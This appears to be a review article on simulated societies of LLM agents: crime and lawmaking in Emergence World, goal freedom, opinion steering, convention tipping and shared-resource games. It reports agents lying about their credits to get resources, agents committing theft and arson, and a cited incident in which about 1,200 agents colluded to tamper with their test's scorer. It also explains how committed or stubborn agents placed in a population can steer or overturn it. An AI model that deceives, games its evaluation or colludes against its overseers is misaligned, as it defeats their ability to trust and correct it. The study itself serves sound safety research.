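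Each society starts with ten agents in a simulated town of more than 40 locations, including a town hall, a library and a police station. The agents act by calling more than 120 tools, which let them walk somewhere, send a message, write a blog post, search the internet, hug a neighbour or run code. Each agent also keeps a log of events, a diary and notes on its relationships, so a quarrel on day 3 can still affect what it does on day 12.

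Agents have four needs: energy, knowledge, self-care and influence. Energy is the most urgent, because it falls constantly and an agent dies when its energy reaches zero. To recharge, an agent must go home and spend compute credits, the town's currency. Each agent begins with three credits and can earn more by presenting its achievements at regular meetings, where the others vote on who deserves a grant. It can also ask for credits or steal them. A theft takes all the victim's credits, up to ten, and can leave the victim unable to recharge.

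Any agent at the town hall can propose a law, which passes once 70 per cent of the agents support it. The proposer counts as a supporter, so with ten agents alive a proposal needs six more votes. A language model acting as town clerk then carries out the decision. It can amend the constitution, add a tool, create or remove an agent, or change some of the simulation's settings. An amendment that only adds words to the constitution is a stated rule, but a change to the settings can create an enforced limit.

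The simulator already enforced some limits, such as letting agents vote only at the town hall and do research only at the library. But the designers prohibited theft, violence and arson only in words, and they gave agents a working tool for each. They warned in the punching tool's description that assault is illegal, and in the arson tool's description they called arson an extreme criminal act.

The instructions also gave agents reasons to commit these crimes. They list punching and intimidation among the ways to gain influence, but also label physical violence as criminal. The arson tool is for an agent "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". Each agent also has a role with its own aim, and some roles encourage trouble. The intelligence specialist is supposed to take whatever it can, and the conflict mediator is instructed to manufacture conflict. Akkil and colleagues included the criminal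 tools deliberately, to create moral dilemmas. The design is reasonable for comparing models, but the amount of crime is weak evidence of what agents would do under neutral instructions.

The agents therefore had a lot of freedom in their procedure and actions, and they did not have to ask a person before acting. They had less freedom over their goals, because the designers wrote their roles.

### Five worlds

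Akkil and colleagues ran five copies of the town. In each of four towns, all ten agents used the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini). The fifth town mixed the four models. The table combines the paper's results with totals the team gave to the press. IFLScience quotes the team's crime counts, and Gizmodo reports the number of proposals in the last three towns.

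| World | Agents alive at the end | Recorded crimes | Lawmaking | New articles in the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 58 proposals, 98% of votes in favour | 32 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | 55–85% of votes in favour | 12 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 | 59 proposals, 37% rejected | 15 |
| Grok | 0 | 183 | 10 proposals, 80% passed | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 2 proposals, no votes | 0 |

The Grok agents all died within about four days. On the first evening, the intelligence specialist punched the conflict mediator, who immediately punched back. About an hour later, the resource strategist threatened the mediator and stole its credits. By the end of the day, five agents had broken the rules. According to the paper, agents die only when their energy runs out or the others vote to remove them. But crime can hasten death, because theft takes the credits an agent needs to recharge, and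 arson closes a building, possibly the agent's home, for four hours.

Crime did not always lead to collapse. The Gemini agents committed 683 crimes, or about four and a half per agent per day, and all ten survived.

The GPT-5-mini agents died out after failing to take the actions they needed to survive, the team told IFLScience. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok AI Caused Total Societal Collapse in Just Four Days*, their run ended after seven days. They committed hardly any crimes, never voted and published 12 posts, compared with 249 in the Claude world. Fewer than a quarter of the town's buildings were visited by three or more agents. An operator who counted only crimes would rank this world second of the five. The agents had the same permissions as those in the other towns but made little use of them, so their failure probably reflects the model's capability or habits. A simulator that added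 missing steps to plans, like the one in AIvilization, might have kept them alive for as long as their credits lasted.

### What the agents did with their laws

The Claude agents passed twelve laws on the first day, including a tax on inactive agents, a requirement that public claims be testable, and a system of reputation scores. Although instructed not to vote for everything, they cast 98 per cent of their votes in favour. Akkil and colleagues treat a share above 85 per cent as a sign of rubber-stamping.

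The voting procedure may exaggerate how much the agents agreed. A proposal passed automatically as soon as six agents besides the proposer supported it, so up to three opponents might never have had the chance to vote. The Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, an average of 5.7 per proposal, as expected if voting usually stopped at the sixth vote.

A long constitution also doesn't show that the agents changed how they lived, because Akkil and colleagues counted new articles but did not measure whether anyone obeyed them. The agents could change what was possible in the town, but they mostly added stated rules. Across all five worlds, they added only two tools of their own, which they used nine times in total.

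The survivors in the mixed world tried to use their laws to replace the agents that had died. They proposed creating an agent called Lux, and the clerk marked the proposal as implemented. They then passed a welcome protocol and published a welcome letter, but Lux never appeared in the town. An operator who read only the record of laws would have believed the population had grown.

The 70 per cent rule also becomes stricter as a population shrinks, assuming that dead agents no longer count. A law needs seven votes in a population of ten, but it needs all three in a population of three, because two out of three is only 67 per cent.

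### Lies in the town without crime

Agents need no special tool to lie, so counting tool calls does not reveal their lies. Akkil and colleagues therefore had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read all 70,489 actions from the five worlds and flag possible deceptions. They then checked each flag against the record of credit transfers and other logs.

The Claude world had 18 confirmed deceptions about resources. In a typical case, an agent told several neighbours that it had no credits, would soon shut down and needed one credit from each of them, when according to the record it still had some. There were 12 confirmed deceptions of all kinds in the mixed world, five in the Gemini world, four in the Grok world and none in the GPT-5-mini world.

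These totals allow only a rough comparison, in which the Claude agents look more dishonest than the others. A false claim sent to five neighbours counts as five deceptions, and the Claude world's 29 flags came from about six episodes. The researchers set aside eleven of those flags, which concerned experiments in which agents spread false claims to see who would believe them. The Claude world also lasted longer than the Grok world, and both had about one confirmed deception per day.

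Checking confirmed only 12 of the language model's 28 flags in the mixed world and five of its 16 in the Gemini world. The model had sometimes flagged an agent for truthfully reporting someone else's theft or arson. The check could not find lies that the model had missed, so all of these totals are minimums.

In the same records, offers to break the rules were much more common than completed deals. The Grok agents offered to buy votes about 25 times and offered bribes five times. Across all the worlds, the researchers could confirm only two vote trades, one of which the recipient later refunded, and no completed bribes. A monitoring program that counted suspicious messages would have greatly overestimated how much corruption took place.

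The Claude world had no flags until day 10, when the first two appeared, and the number then rose to 29. A one-week test would have shown no crime and no detectable lying. This is probably the study's best evidence for running simulations longer.

The crimes are weaker evidence for it. Fortune (2026) quotes the simulation's creators as writing that over long periods agents "do not simply follow static rules mechanically". But the Grok agents broke the rules within hours, the Gemini agents broke them at a nearly constant rate, and the Claude agents committed no crimes in 15 days. None of these patterns shows agents gradually starting to disregard a rule they had obeyed at first.

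Akkil and colleagues also suggest that operators could predict early how a town will turn out, because the five crime counts had diverged within a week. This is plausible for crime, but the researchers noticed the pattern after the runs were over. Testing it would require recording forecasts a few days into new runs and comparing them with the outcomes. Forecasts based on crime counts would still have missed the deceptions in the Claude world.

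### Mixing the models

In the mixed world, two agents used Claude, two used GPT-5-mini, three used Grok and three used Gemini. The table compares the percentage of their actions that broke the rules against violence, theft and arson with the percentage for agents in towns where every agent used the same model.

| Model | Single-model world | Mixed world |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% |
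| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude | 0% | 0.04% |

Akkil and colleagues call this pattern "normative drift". They argue that an agent's conduct depends partly on the conduct of those around it, so a model that is safe on its own may be less safe among other models. The results for the Grok agents support the first part of this claim, since their rate was about ten times lower in the mixed world than in their own. Violence led to more violence in the all-Grok world, and Grok agents may have had less to retaliate against among calmer neighbours.

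The evidence from Claude consists of three acts by one agent. Kade, whose role was to take risks, broke no rules in 1,826 actions in the Claude world. In the mixed world, a Gemini agent called Flora twice burned down Kade's home and the library. On day 10, Kade threatened Flora and stole from it twice, its only violations in 4,122 actions. This suggests that provocation can lead an otherwise peaceful agent to break rules, though the increase is far too small to establish a general effect.

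The averages for the other models also depend on a few individuals. Flora and another Gemini agent, Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations (91 per cent). Flora broke the rules in 7.8 per cent of its actions and Mira in 3.1 per cent, but the third Gemini agent did so in only 0.6 per cent. Their roles also differed, so the fall in Gemini's average from 5.3 to 4.2 per cent may reflect which roles the model received. A fairer comparison would follow the same three roles in both worlds. Akkil and colleagues compare one role this way. The agent in Kade's role broke the rules in 3.6 per cent of its actions in the Grok world and in none of them in the Claude world.

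The paper also describes the mixed world in two incompatible ways. It attributes the Grok agents' restraint to a low-violation majority, but elsewhere praises the Claude agents for continuing their research among a high-violation majority. The first description is accurate, since eight of the ten agents committed only 21 violations between them.

Press reports give a higher total for the mixed world. IFLScience reports the team's figure of 352 crimes, which Gizmodo repeats, while the paper counts 237 (158 acts of violence, 24 thefts and 55 arsons). Definitions do not explain the difference, because the researchers define crimes as successful punches, thefts and arsons, and the 237 also includes Kade's threat, so it should be the larger number. The 237 may be an undercount, since the paper's breakdown lists 28 arsons by Flora and its account of Flora's campaign gives 56, but even counting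 every arson in the town twice would raise the total only to 292. The 352 may come from another run or another method of counting. The 237 is the figure that matches the rates above, because the paper calculates them from the same breakdown.

In their paper, Akkil and colleagues suggest that crime in the mixed world levelled off because the behaviour had reached saturation or the agents had developed some restraint. In IFLScience, however, the team says that the count levelled off when seven of the agents died. This seems the better explanation, since the dead agents could no longer commit crimes.

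### The case for enforced limits

Akkil and colleagues argue that designers should not rely on prohibitions written into prompts. They cite Wolf and colleagues (2024), who showed mathematically that if a model has any chance of producing some behaviour, some prompt of limited length will bring it out. Because a stated rule can therefore fail under enough pressure, they propose using enforced limits alongside the model's own training, government by the agents, and outside monitoring.

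The argument is reasonable, although the result shows only that a harmful prompt exists, and ordinary neighbours may never write it. But the experiment did not test the argument, because every town had the same tools, prohibitions and enforced limits, and only the model differed. The results show that how well a stated rule works depends heavily on the model, since identical prohibitions accompanied no crimes in one town and 683 in another. They do not show what would have happened if the simulator had blocked arson, or if the agents had needed permission to use certain tools.

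A direct test would be to run the Gemini town several times with the arson tool and several times without it. Arson would fall to zero by design, so the informative results would be the survival rate and the number of other crimes. An agent like Flora might turn to theft instead. In the Claude world, blocking the three criminal tools would have made no difference, because no agent used them. Preventing the deceptions there would require another kind of limit, such as having the simulator display every agent's exact balance.

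The study is also limited as a comparison of models. Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times and found the overall outcomes consistent, but they report only one representative run per world, so readers cannot see how much the crime counts varied. To save money, they used cheaper models instead of each company's best. They ran a version of Grok that does not reason before it answers, while Claude Sonnet is not Anthropic's smallest model, so some of the differences between the towns may come from capability. They say that the study should not serve as a ranking of models.

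### Changing what agents are told to want

*TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, kept the model the same and changed other features of a simulated society, including how much the instructions told agents about what to pursue. This feature is close to agents' freedom to choose goals, which the Emergence World study kept fixed.

Twenty agents start on a grid of 50 by 50 squares. Each begins with 50 units of energy, loses one per step and dies when it runs out, or after 100 steps at the latest. Agents can eat, give energy to neighbours, take it from them and produce offspring. They can also leave written notes, called artifacts, which others can read and edit even after the author has died. Each run lasts at most 3,000 steps and ends earlier if every agent dies.

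In the standard condition, food is scarce and the instructions tell agents that they have no set goal and may choose their own. The researchers changed parts of this set-up and ran each of the eight conditions five times. The table gives average results for six of them.

| Condition | What changed | Steps until the run ended | Notes per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | 1,671 | 5.3 |
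| No motivation | The instructions explain only the rules of the world | 1,590 | 2.3 |
| Creative | The instructions tell agents to create and innovate | 108 | 9.6 |
| Long memory | Agents see their last 20 steps instead of one | 755 | 2.8 |
| Abundance | Long memory and plentiful food | 419 | 3.7 |
| Inert notes | Agents can write notes but never read them | 2,251 | 3.3 |

The creative agents wrote a lot and hardly looked for food or reproduced. Their populations lasted an average of 108 steps, barely longer than one agent's maximum lifespan. The researchers conclude that too much outside motivation makes a society unstable and too little discourages creative work. The claim about too much motivation goes further than the evidence, because they tried only one strongly worded goal, and it distracted the agents from survival. A population told to gather food and raise offspring might have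 outlived all the others.

The comparison between the standard and no-motivation conditions is more relevant to autonomy. The standard instructions tell agents that they are free and suggest what they might do, such as exploring, cooperating or fighting. Agents given these suggestions wrote more than twice as many notes as those without them. The populations survived for about the same time, and with five runs per condition, the 81-step difference could easily be chance. Because neither condition gave agents a goal, the comparison is better evidence about the effect of encouragement than about the effect of freedom.

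The averages also don't show how predictable each condition was. The standard condition's average of 1,671 steps could come from two populations that reached the 3,000-step limit and three that died out at about step 786.

Changes to the environment also had large effects. Agents that could not read notes survived longest, perhaps because they had less text to deal with, but they were also less generous and more aggressive towards one another. Abundant food shortened the life of the population compared with long memory alone, and groups of agents more often fought over territory. The researchers blame the effect of long memory on the extra burden of information. That may be specific to the fairly small model they used, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. (They measured survival directly, but they relied on Claude models to label behaviour as generous or aggressive.)

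The agents used notes to make rules and to mislead one another. One agent posted a warning that food was scarce in the south, but wrote in its reasoning that it wanted to keep others away. At step 2,603, an agent posted a note ordering everyone to report to a particular square and threatening "decisive action" against those who refused. Agents soon posted notes declaring independence and rejecting such orders. At step 2,790, an agent posted a new note that again demanded obedience and threatened destruction. The author of the step 2,603 note must have been dead by then, since no agent lives longer than 100 steps.

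Unlike the laws in Emergence World, these orders had no clerk to carry them out. A note could influence only the agents that read it, and the most its author could do to punish disobedience was take energy from a neighbour. An operator could inspect or delete the notes, which would be easier than correcting the memories of many separate agents. But deleting them all would remove a means of cooperation along with the commands.

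### Agents with no task

In a society, other agents and the need to survive limit how freely an agent can choose its goals. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) removed both. Each agent ran alone and was told that it had no task and could do what it wanted. It could save notes to memory and write to a human operator, who normally wrote only in reply. Each agent ran for ten cycles, and its final message in each cycle became a private note to itself in the next.

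Szeider ran six models three times each and sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. Some agents gave themselves a project and worked through it. Others ran experiments on their own behaviour, and the rest developed philosophical ideas about their own nature.

| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
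| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

One o3 agent began by reading about ant colonies, which find short routes by following scent trails. It proposed a scent that would repel ants from bad routes, turned the idea into an algorithm, and wrote a program to test it. It had no way to run the program, so it worked through the steps itself and found four bugs. A Gemini agent predicted that it would begin its next cycle by writing to the operator, but it began by rereading its description of itself. It decided to predict only the general type of action next time.

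Three of the six models each followed a single pattern in all their runs. If patterns had been assigned to runs at random, in proportion to their overall frequency, that many models would have been uniform only about 3 per cent of the time. The agents were therefore partly predictable even though they were free to choose their goals. An operator who knew that the model was GPT-5 could have expected it to start a project, but could not have known what the project would be about. With Grok 4, the operator would have had to guess even the general pattern.

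Some of this consistency may come from the experiment's settings. Szeider ran the models at low temperatures, which reduce random variation in their answers, and started every run with the same text. But the settings cannot fully explain the consistency, because Grok 4 ran at a temperature of zero and still followed a different pattern each time.

The agents also differed in how often they chose to write to their human operator. Sonnet agents did so about eight times per run, while o3 agents averaged less than once. One Opus agent dropped a line of thought about mathematical logic after the operator questioned it in a reply, so even these agents did not choose their goals entirely alone.

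Szeider found that no agent asked for more capabilities or tried to continue past the end of its session. This is only mildly reassuring because the agents had just ten cycles, very few tools, no credits to steal and no rivals. In Emergence World, Kade also broke no rules until another agent burned down its home.

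## How agents influence one another and how a population can be steered

When agents respond to one another, as Kade did to the arson, a few agents that never change their minds can shift the rest. An operator can use such agents to steer the population without rewriting any agent's instructions or putting an orchestrator in charge. Anyone else who can get an agent into the population can do the same.

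### One source and ten followers

Suppose ten bakers charge 3.00 for a loaf and the operator wants them to charge 2.50. The operator opens one more bakery, the source, which always charges 2.50. Each of the ten original bakers, the followers, sets tomorrow's price partly by what the others charge today and partly by its original opinion that bread should cost 3.00. The followers no longer undercut one another as the coded bakers did.

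The Friedkin–Johnsen model, named after the two researchers who published it in 1990, describes this mixture with a single number for each agent, a, which lies between 0 and 1. Every round, the agent's new view is

(1 − a) × (the weighted average of the views it hears) + a × (its own starting view).

An agent with an a of 1, such as the source, never changes its view. If a is 0 for every agent, agents average what they hear, and the formula becomes the older DeGroot model. According to the 2026 paper *Intransigence or compromise*, the views settle if at least one agent has an a above 0 and influence can travel, directly or through others, from any agent to any other. Each final view is then a weighted average of the starting views.

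To simplify the arithmetic, call a price of 3.00 a view of 0 and a price of 2.50 a view of 1. The followers start at 0 and the source stays at 1. Each follower gives the source 10 per cent of its social attention and its fellow followers the other 90 per cent. The followers are identical, so they share one view, x, and once it stops changing it must satisfy x = (1 − a)(0.1 + 0.9x). Solving for x gives

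x = (1 − a)(0.1) / (1 − 0.9(1 − a)).

| a | View after 3 rounds | Final view | Final price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.91 | 2.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 2.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 2.95 |

Followers with no attachment to their starting view end up exactly where the operator wants them. With an attachment of only 10 per cent, they move about 47 per cent of the way. In each round, such a follower takes 9 per cent of its view from the source, 10 per cent from its own starting view and 81 per cent from other followers. The other followers' views are also mixtures of the source and starting views, so the final mixture is 9 parts source to 10 parts starting view, and 9/19 is about 0.47. *Opinion dynamics in social networks with stubborn agents* (2016) describes the starting views as leaders that never move. In these terms, the operator's source is one of eleven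 leaders.

A short test would hardly reveal the problem, because after three rounds followers with an a of 0.1 have moved almost as far as followers with an a of 0. The operator could compensate by having the source charge less than the target price, but to bring these followers to 2.50 the source would have to charge 1.94, which is less than a loaf costs to make.

The formula also applies to a hostile source. If a would-be cartel opens a bakery that charges 3.50 and the operator does nothing, followers with an a of 0 all end up at 3.50, while followers with an a of 0.1 stop at 3.24. An operator who removes the agents' independence to make them easier to steer therefore has to keep every other persistent source out of the population, or at least get more of the followers' attention than any such source does.

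The number a measures independence from other agents, which is only one part of autonomy. A baker with an a of 1 ignores its rivals, but the designer may still have fixed its price range, its procedure and its starting view, and it may need permission for every change.

### How well the formula fits language models

*Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimated these weights for five language models. The researchers assigned each of five copies of a model a different attitude, from strongly positive to strongly negative, then had the copies discuss a fictional person called Noah for 20 rounds. A separate program scored how positive each message was.

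The average a ranged from about 0.02 for Mistral Large to 0.18 for GPT-4o mini. In the bakery example, the final view would be 0.82 with Mistral Large's value and 0.32 with GPT-4o mini's, so the operator could get most of the desired change or less than a third of it, depending on the model.

The estimates are rough. The formula has five adjustable numbers for each agent, including the weights the agent gives to the others, and only 19 changes of view to explain, so a good fit is fairly easy to achieve. Mistral Large, apparently the most compliant model, also fitted worst. The researchers kept each agent's first message in its prompt when they tested this model of influence, so a depends partly on the prompt. A designer could probably lower a by deleting that message.

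He and colleagues chose a fictional person so that the models would have no opinion of their own. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) instead had agents argue about contested topics. They found that the agents' views drifted towards a position that depended on the model and the topic. The influence of this position is separate from that of the neighbours' views and the agent's assigned starting view. Adding it to the formula reduced the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88 per cent.

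Such a pull can prevent the operator from lowering the price. Suppose the followers have no attachment to their starting price, but their model gives a weight of 0.1 to the idea that a fair loaf costs 3.50. If the source charges 2.50 throughout, the price settles at 3.03, slightly higher than where it began. The bakers are resisting the source, but it would be odd to call this independent judgement, since the opinion comes from the model's training. Writing a different starting view into their instructions would have no lasting effect, though changing the model might.

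The formula with this extra pull is still linear, so twice the push produces twice the movement. Other studies found behaviour that adding another constant term would not capture. In *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025), some groups of LLM agents shifted sharply towards neutrality on nuclear energy, whereas the Friedkin–Johnsen model produced a gradual change. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) reports that the model fits ten rounds of discussion after the fact better than it forecasts the later rounds from the early ones, which is a limitation for an operator, who needs the forecast.

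*BOUNDARY_SYNC* (2026) questions the assumption, shared by all these models, that influence accumulates inside an agent from round to round. Its data suggest that LLM agents respond only to what is currently in their prompt. If so, the source's influence could vanish as soon as its messages drop out of the followers' prompts, whereas in the DeGroot model, followers who had all reached 2.50 would stay there after the source closed.

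### A leader at the end or in the middle

All ten followers hear the source equally, but in most populations an agent hears some neighbours more than others. For example, on a street of three bakeries, each baker might see only the prices next door. The operator sets the price at one bakery, the leader. Every night, each of the other two bakers closes half the gap between their own price and each neighbour's. Neither holds on to a starting price.

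In control theory, such a group is controllable if the leader can bring the followers to any combination of prices. Kalman's rank test checks this by tracing how one brief change in the leader's price affects the followers. Suppose the leader raises its price by 1.00 for one day and then returns it to normal.

| Leader's position | Effect on the followers after one night | Effect after two nights |
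|---|---|---|
| At the end | Near baker +0.50, far baker 0 | Near baker 0, far baker +0.25 |
| In the middle | Both bakers +0.50 | Both bakers +0.25 |

The test represents each effect as a column of numbers and finds the rank, which is the largest number of columns that can be chosen so that none is a multiple or combination of the others. For the leader at the end, the columns are (0.50, 0) and (0, 0.25), so the rank is 2. This equals the number of followers, so the leader can steer them separately. For the leader in the middle, the columns are (0.50, 0.50) and (0.25, 0.25). One is twice the other, so the rank is 1, and the leader can only move both followers together.

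For example, if everyone starts at 3.00 and the leader at the end charges 2.00 on Monday and 3.00 on Tuesday, then on Wednesday the near baker charges 3.00 and the far baker 2.75. A leader in the middle could not make the two followers' prices differ with any sequence of prices, because both followers hear the same thing and respond in the same way.

A line of any length can be controlled from its end, a result that Hsu and Yang (2019) describe as well known in *Generalizing Laplacian Controllability of Paths*. Symmetry is the problem with controlling it from the middle. According to *The Controllability and Structural Controllability of Laplacian Dynamics* (2022), followers with matching connections need inputs of their own. *Laplacian Controllability of Threshold Graphs* (2017) points out that symmetry rules out control but that a network without it may still be uncontrollable, so an operator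 can't simply look for a network without symmetry.

Being controllable in this sense is of limited use. The leader at the end can bring the two followers to different prices but can't keep them there. By Thursday the far baker has moved to 2.88, whatever the leader charges on Wednesday. The leader in the middle is also better at moving both followers to the same price. It can bring them from 3.00 to 2.50 overnight by charging 2.00 for a day, while the leader at the end needs two nights and has to charge 1.00 on the first day.

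Differences between the followers can help the operator. If one baker closed half the gap each night and the other only a quarter, even a leader in the middle could steer them separately, because they would respond differently. Copies of one model with the same instructions have few such differences, so an operator who wants them to do different things may have to contact each one.

### Conventions and the minorities that overturn them

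In the bakery example, even a small persistent source moves its followers a little. Agents that need to agree on something can instead keep a convention under light pressure and then abandon it all at once.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli studied this with a naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). The program repeatedly picks two agents at random, and each chooses a letter without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees the results of its last five games but isn't told that it belongs to a population, and nothing rewards population-wide agreement.

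When 24 agents chose among ten letters, they all settled on the same one within about 15 rounds with three of the four models, and took longer with Llama 2. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

Testing the agents individually would not have shown which letter would win. Given only Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with no history chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, yet all 40 populations settled on M. The preference appeared only once agents had a history. An agent that had played M against Q, then Q against M, chose M next 85 per cent of the time, but an agent with the opposite history chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. Differences like this accumulated over many games.

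The researchers then started populations in full agreement on one letter and added committed agents, which always played the other letter. The table gives how many committed agents were needed to overturn the agreement. M is the letter that populations favoured when they started with no history.

| Model | Population | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
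| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means that Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any committed agents. Llama 2 populations abandoned M only when committed agents were a majority. These numbers are specific to the set-up. The Llama 3 agents remembered only three games instead of five. For the other models, the population had 30 rounds to switch, so smaller groups might succeed if they had longer.

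A simple rule shows why a threshold appears. Suppose each ordinary agent in a large population uses the new word only if at least three of its last five partners used it. If 15 per cent of the population is committed to the new word, few ordinary agents meet three partners who use it in five games, and use of the word levels off at about 20 per cent. With 17 per cent committed, enough agents switch to cause further switches, and eventually everyone uses the word. No single weight in the Friedkin–Johnsen formula produces a jump like this.

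The rule can also represent more independent agents. If they switch only when four of their last five partners use the new word, the threshold rises from just under 17 per cent to about 40 per cent. Ashery and colleagues showed how easily different populations tip by changing the model and the number of committed agents. They did not change how much contrary evidence an agent needed, so the effect of greater independence remains an inference.

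The position of the committed agents also matters. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, placed 10,000 agents on networks and let them play only with their neighbours. Each agent followed a table of probabilities that earlier researchers had extracted from one of four language models, rather than querying a model for every move. The table below gives the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention.

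| Where the committed agents are | Network with a few large hubs | Network with more even connections |
|---|---|---|
| Best-connected positions | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Random positions | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| Least-connected positions | 34.9% | 15.4% |

On the network with hubs, an operator or attacker who can choose positions needs about 260 agents instead of 1,600. The average for the best-connected positions is 9 per cent, so this is sometimes harder than the medians suggest. Spreading connections more evenly makes hubs less valuable to an attacker, but it also makes the population easier to overturn from random positions and much easier from the edges. A designer should therefore consider which positions an outsider could realistically obtain.

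Changing the network occasionally changed the outcome even without committed agents. Populations of 10,000 GPT-4o agents choosing between "she" and "he" always settled on "she" when every agent could meet every other, but 95 per cent of populations settled on "he" when each agent had only four fixed neighbours. An operator who had tested these agents only in a fully mixed population would have wrongly predicted "she" for the second network. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, however, the same word won most runs on every network.

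An operator who finds that a population resists one rival convention cannot assume that it will resist the others. In *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), committed agents making up 3 per cent of a DeepSeek population were enough to replace one convention with another, but the reverse change took more than 63 per cent. Moving the population to a third convention first sometimes reduced the total number of committed agents needed to reach a difficult target. An attacker needs to find only one such route, although fewer than one in ten of the two-step routes reduced the total.

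### Agents that share a lake

In the naming game, every agent gains from agreement, but agents that share a limited resource also have a reason to break any agreement they reach. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem with a simulation called GovSim. In one version, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, learn what the others caught, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, fishing ends for good.

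If each agent catches 10 tons a month, 50 tons remain and the lake refills every month. If each catches 12, the lake starts the second month with 80 tons and the third with 40, and the agents empty it that month. Over a year, the restrained agents catch at least 600 tons in total, compared with 160 for the others.

Most of the 15 models that Piatti and colleagues tested emptied the resource almost at once. The best, GPT-4o, preserved it for the full 12 months in 53.3 per cent of runs across three versions of the problem with the same arithmetic. All of these models are far behind current ones, so the survival rates are mainly of historical interest.

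Comparing runs with and without communication is more relevant to steering. For the four models that preserved the resource in more than 10 per cent of runs, removing communication increased overuse by 22 per cent (the paper's introduction gives 21). In most conversations, the agents agreed on a catch at or below the sustainable level. When the researchers asked models to choose a catch on their own, the best model chose a sustainable amount only about 30 per cent of the time.

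Preventing agents from talking can deprive them of information about one another's catches as well as the chance to bargain. *Theory of Scene* (2026) separates the two in its version of GovSim, where agents cannot talk but still see every earlier catch. That design could show how much agents can coordinate just by watching one another.

Piatti and colleagues also helped the agents without adding a leader, by telling each one that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. The resource then lasted four months longer on average. The researchers attribute this to a form of moral reasoning in which agents consider what would happen if everybody did the same. But the message also gave agents the sustainable amount, which many models had trouble calculating, so the improvement may have come partly from sparing them the calculation.

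In another test, a greedy newcomer joined four GPT-4o agents who had had three months to settle on a way of sharing. The survival rate fell from 53.3 to 33.3 per cent, or from eight to five of the 15 runs (five for each of three versions), which could easily be chance. However, the total catch fell by almost half and was divided much less equally. In one run, the other agents persuaded the newcomer to catch less. The established group could therefore steer the newcomer, which was not a committed agent like those in the naming game.

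Later studies change the social structure among the agents who share the lake. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) adds elected leaders, and *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) assigns relationships to the agents and arranges groups of five in a chain, a star or a tree. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reviews work since GovSim and concludes that outcomes also depend on how norms form, on differences in power and on mechanisms designed to sustain cooperation. A model's survival rate in one set-up is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in another.

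Communication can also help agents cooperate against the operator's wishes. Passaro and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and worked together to tamper with the program that scored their test. This led to a successful cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Cutting off all messages might have prevented that coordination, but in GovSim it made agents more likely to overfish.

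## Handing decisions to people and the limits of supervision

With deferral, an agent hands some of its decisions to a person, who may know more than the agent or may have to answer for the result. Adding a stubborn agent to the population or cutting off messages, by contrast, changes what agents hear but leaves every decision to them. A person can answer only so many questions, so the designer has to choose which decisions an agent refers, how long it waits for an answer, and what it does if none comes.

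### When an agent should ask

Suppose an LLM baker receives a large order from a customer who has been slow to pay. If the baker decides alone whether to accept, its decision is worth 6 coins on average. The operator knows the customer better, so the operator's decision is worth 10. But the customer is impatient, and every minute of waiting costs 1 coin. If the operator replies after t minutes, asking is worth 10 − t coins, which is more than 6 only if t is less than 4. When reply times vary, t can be replaced by the average reply time, so asking is better only if that average is under four minutes.

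*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) builds a general theory on this comparison. The value of a decision is its quality minus the loss caused by delay in making it. An agent that asks does not know when, or whether, the answer will come, so it weights each possible reply time by its probability.

Earlier systems mostly let agents either decide alone or ask and wait. Scerri and colleagues let an agent plan a sequence in which control can change hands several times, which they call a transfer-of-control strategy. The baker could ask the operator, wait up to five minutes, and then decide for itself. It could also promise the customer an answer by tomorrow, which loses some goodwill but gives the operator longer to reply. The extra time is most useful when a reply is neither almost certain nor very unlikely. It doesn't help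 if the operator is about to answer anyway or is asleep.

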